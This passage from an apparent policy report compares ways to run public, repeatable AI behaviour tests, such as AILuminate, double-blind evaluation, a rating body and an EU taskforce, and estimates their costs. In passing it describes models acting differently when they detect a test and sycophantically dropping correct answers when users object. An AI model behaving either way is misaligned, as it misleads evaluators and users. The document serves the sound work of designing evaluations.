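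Behavioural tests have no such natural supply, so somebody has to write each scenario and decide what counts as misbehaviour. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, whereas a protein's structure stays the same whether or not anyone is testing a prediction of it.

In both contests, teams normally run their own systems and send in the results, which would also be a problem for a sycophancy test. A developer could try several settings and submit the replies that made its model look least sycophantic. Organisers would have to run the models themselves, at least for commercial entrants with something to gain.

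The joint exercises of national AI institutes are the nearest existing equivalent. According to UK AISI, Singapore's and Britain's institutes each led one part of the 2025 exercise on AI agents. The institutes could repeat one part of such an exercise on a fixed date each year, which would give them a schedule similar to TREC's without asking developers to score themselves.

### An industry consortium

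AILuminate tests whether chatbots give harmful replies in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. For each language, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that a system should score about the same on both sets unless someone has trained it on the public one. In the version described there, each exchange consists of one prompt and one graded reply, so the benchmark cannot measure whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects.

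For the first release, MLCommons selected the developers of greatest public interest and worked with them to choose one advanced model and one cheaper model each. It also let sponsors include their own systems. This secured participation quickly, but it gave the companies a say in which of their models were publicly evaluated.

Developers can also rehearse with a private practice test, which uses about half of the full prompt set and the same grading system as the official test, and predicts the official result very closely. They can use it to fix problems before the official test, which is useful, but also to hold back a model that would do badly. A public series would need to test released models whether or not their developers felt ready.

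AILuminate's grades make comparisons over time harder. They depend on how a system compares with a reference drawn from the safest small open models:

- Excellent means that fewer than 0.1% of replies break the rules.
- Very Good means less than half the reference's rate.
- Good means between half and one and a half times the reference's rate.
- Fair means more than one and a half times the reference's rate.
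- Poor means more than three times the reference's rate.

If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of replies and a chatbot does so in 2.5%, the chatbot's grade is Good. If a later version of the benchmark uses a reference that breaks them in 1%, the same chatbot's grade drops to Fair even though its behaviour has not changed, so readers need the underlying rates to track changes over time.

The consortium has given more thought than most benchmark developers to keeping a test up to date. MLCommons (2026) cites an assessment of 26 AI benchmarks in which the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. Under the consortium's new maintenance system, staff will measure how well prompts separate models, replace those that no longer do so well, and check whether the remaining set still covers every category and difficulty level. Human reviewers will handle replies that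 the automated grader flags as ambiguous, and each prompt will carry a record of its author, date and purpose.

Thousands of requests for dangerous material would normally trigger a provider's abuse filters, so MLCommons arranges approved channels with developers. These channels also let developers identify which traffic is a test. Ordinary accounts would be better for testing sycophancy, since disputing an answer is unlikely to trigger a filter.

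A pilot in August 2026 addressed a different weakness, the risk that a developer will see the hidden questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models with MLCommons, Singapore's institute and two other organisations. The test ran inside a secure computing environment, so the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and Google could not see the questions. This protects a hidden test much better than a promise not to keep logs, but it does not stop the model from recognising the test.

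MLCommons removes model names from its reports on all benchmarks still in development. It did this for a draft benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks, which focused on open-weight models. This is a fair way to try out a method, but readers can't use the results to choose a model or track one over time.

### A public standards taskforce

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes a body of vetted researchers within the institutions that the EU's AI Act created. It would maintain a shared list of risks and publish standards for evaluating them, updated about once a year. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit the methods and results of tests run by developers, regulators and others, but would not normally run tests itself.

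The standards would aim for reproducibility, internal validity, external validity and portability. A test is internally valid if its results reflect the model and not a flaw in the test, and externally valid if they are a guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. It is portable if different organisations can run it without rebuilding their software.

Shared software could help with portability. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval* describes an open-source platform that no single organisation controls, adapted for Europe from a Chinese one. Such a platform makes a common test easier to run, but somebody still has to choose the test and pay for the runs.

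The taskforce would secure participation through the Act's legal duties and through developers' commitments to provide documents, data and deep access to models. Paskov and colleagues cite the EU's 2022 code on disinformation as a precedent. Under that code, companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft agreed to support an independent body that would vet researchers for access to data. Paskov and colleagues also use the American board that oversees company auditors as a model for supervising evaluators. Neither precedent shows how to keep a test's results comparable over the years.

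The proposal would not by itself produce a public series of comparable results. The taskforce would publish standards rather than scores, and two developers could follow excellent standards and still run different tests. The taskforce could solve this by designating one test for each behaviour and asking all developers for their results.

### How the designs score

The table judges each design by its rules or stated plans, against the five conditions for a public, repeatable measure.

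| Design | States what it measures | Fixes and documents the method | Avoids relying on the developer's word | Covers successive models | Publishes on schedule, whatever the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers for every release | Partly: this depends on the tests developers pick | Yes: everyone gets the same standard setup | Yes, if the submitted model matches the released one | Partly: a developer could drop a test | Partly: results appear at launch, but only for requested tests |
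| Rating body | Yes: the test protocols are public | Yes: tests stay the same for three years | Yes: testers can buy the product | Mostly: anyone can nominate a model, but someone has to pay | Partly: there are deadlines, but a retest can replace a result |
| Recurring shared tests | Yes: organisers define each task | Partly: entrants face the same task, but tasks change between rounds | Partly: organisers score answers that entrants produce | Partly: developers can stay away | Yes, for those who enter |
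| Industry consortium | Yes, but for harmful content | Yes: each version has a number, and the prompts are hidden | Yes: the consortium runs the official test | Partly: developers and sponsors influence which models enter | Partly: there is no fixed date, and developers can rehearse first |
| Standards taskforce | Yes: it would define risks centrally | Partly: its standards would allow many different tests | Partly: it would audit results that developers often produce | No: it has no common test to repeat | No: it would publish standards, not scores |

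The rating body scores best, mainly because it can obtain a product without the maker's consent. It loses that advantage with models that a company uses only internally. The designs can also borrow from one another. A rating body could publish on a fixed date, as TREC and CASP do, and replace its hidden questions using MLCommons' methods. A taskforce could check the rating body's work and require developers to cooperate where an ordinary account does not give enough access.

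### What a year of testing might cost

The budget here is illustrative, and its prices and working times are assumptions. Suppose a programme tests 12 models a year for six behaviours. For each behaviour it has about 690 scenarios and runs each one ten times per model. That gives the 6,880 trials needed to tell a rate of 4% from one of 6% in the earlier password example. Each trial uses 5,000 tokens, at an average price of $10 per million:

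12 × 6 × 6,880 × 5,000 ≈ 2.5 billion tokens, or about $25,000

If the models work as agents and each trial is 100 times longer, the computing power costs about $2.5 million. The table lists the other main costs.

| Cost | Assumptions | Short conversations | Long agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the models | $10 per million tokens | $25,000 | $2.5 million |
| Permanent staff | Eight people at $200,000 each, including overheads | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
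| Writing scenarios | 4,140 scenarios at $75 an hour, with 4 hours for each conversation and 20 for each agent task | $1.2 million | $6.2 million |
| Human grading | Two readers for each of 48,800 transcripts at $50 an hour, with 6 minutes for a conversation and 30 for an agent task | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| **First-year total** | | **$3.4 million** | **$12.7 million** |

The grading figure is based on people reading every transcript the automated grader flags (5.5% of the total) and 300 unflagged transcripts for each model and behaviour. An automated grader that read every transcript in full at the same price would double the computing cost.

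People account for more than 99% of the cost of testing short conversations. Even for agent tasks, writing the scenarios in the first year costs more than twice as much as running them. If the programme replaces a quarter of its scenarios each year after that, the totals fall to about $2.4 million for short conversations and $8.1 million for agent tasks, with computing making up almost a third of the latter. Language models could draft scenarios, as one did for UK AISI's test of supply-chain attacks, but people would still have to check them.

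Very long tasks would make the programme far more expensive. In UK AISI's simulated company network, the median run with GPT-6 Astra cost $429. At that price, 6,880 runs would cost almost $3 million for one model and one behaviour, and the whole programme would spend over $200 million on computing. Evaluators would have to do far fewer runs of these tasks and report only large differences.

Grading also limits how fast results can appear. Grading short conversations would take about 810 hours of reading per model. About 20 people working full-time could finish in a week, which is the minimum notice under the proposal to have outside testers at every release. A smaller team could publish provisional scores at launch and corrected scores a month or two later.

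### Objections to evaluation regimes

Any score that affects sales gives developers a reason to train for the test. Car safety tests are partly meant to encourage this, since a structure that protects a dummy in a standard crash will usually protect a person in a similar one. But a chatbot that learns to resist one scripted objection may give way when a user phrases it differently. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Hiding the questions, replacing them regularly and testing double-blind all make it harder to train for the test. These measures cannot stop a developer from training on similar scenarios, so a programme should also hold back whole types of scenario and report any gap in scores between familiar and unfamiliar types.

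Good scores can also reassure people too much. Paskov and colleagues warn that the mere existence of standards could make AI risks look well managed and reduce investment in other protections. MLCommons cautions that a good AILuminate grade means a system is relatively safe, not free of risk. It also acknowledges that a system could pass by producing nothing useful. A programme can reduce the risk of false reassurance by publishing a separate rate for each behaviour instead of an overall star rating, with margins of error and a list of what it did not test. It should also check whether its scores predict incidents in real use, and drop tests whose scores do not.

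Some people who want governments to ban superintelligence object to any evaluation regime. They argue that developers should have to prove their work is safe before they continue, because leading experts have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They say evaluation shifts the burden of proof to outsiders, since a company can carry on until one of them shows that a particular model is dangerous, and that even then nothing obliges the company to stop. They add that evaluations use money and talent that could go into campaigning for binding laws, and that evaluators who rely on developers for access have a reason not to antagonise them.

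Much of this criticism is fair. American government tests have had little visible effect on release decisions, and a low flip rate does not show whether the next model will be safe to train. But the critics overstate the absence of regulation, since EU law already requires evaluations of the most powerful models and lets the Commission act on serious risks.

A stricter law would also need reliable tests. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new medicine works before they can sell it, and regulators can enforce that rule only because clinical trials are an accepted form of proof. A law that made developers prove that their models rarely deceive users would need an accepted measure of deception. It is harder to judge whether funding evaluations delays such a law, because nobody knows what the same people and money would otherwise have achieved. A public programme can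 at least avoid shifting the burden of proof by reporting measured rates and never certifying a model as safe.

Developers could capture a programme by steering it towards harms they already handle well, without falsifying any results. AILuminate's working group includes technical experts from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia alongside academics and civil society, according to TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*. MLCommons answers that its directors have a duty to the organisation, that it defines tests openly, and that companies have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. The last point is unconvincing because a good grade could help a company sell a model this year.

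Commercial partners do not always get favourable results. Nvidia helped Gray Swan build 12 benchmarks, yet Gray Swan's tracker showed an Nvidia model to be the most vulnerable to prompt injection, with a rate of 94.3%, iAfrica reports. But the prompt-injection benchmark was not one of those 12, so this is only modest evidence of independence. Paskov and colleagues' choice of home for their taskforce also matters for independence, because members of the EU's scientific panel must be independent of industry, while the EU's advisory forum can include industry experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, in either direction, and letting companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A rating body could adopt both rules and give developers no vote on which behaviours or models it tests.

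The last objection is that the science is too young to standardise. Researchers still disagree about what sycophancy covers. SycEval confounds wording with timing, and if a standards body had adopted it in 2025, every later result would have had the same flaw. Paskov and colleagues add that extra procedures could discourage new evaluators and leave existing ones less free to try better methods.

Waiting also has a drawback, because companies withdraw old models and nobody can test them afterwards. A programme could fix each method for one year instead of Euro NCAP's three, run a possible replacement alongside it, and keep every transcript for regrading. It could also begin now with behaviours that are easier to define, such as dropping correct answers, and leave softened feedback until experts agree on whether it counts as sycophancy.
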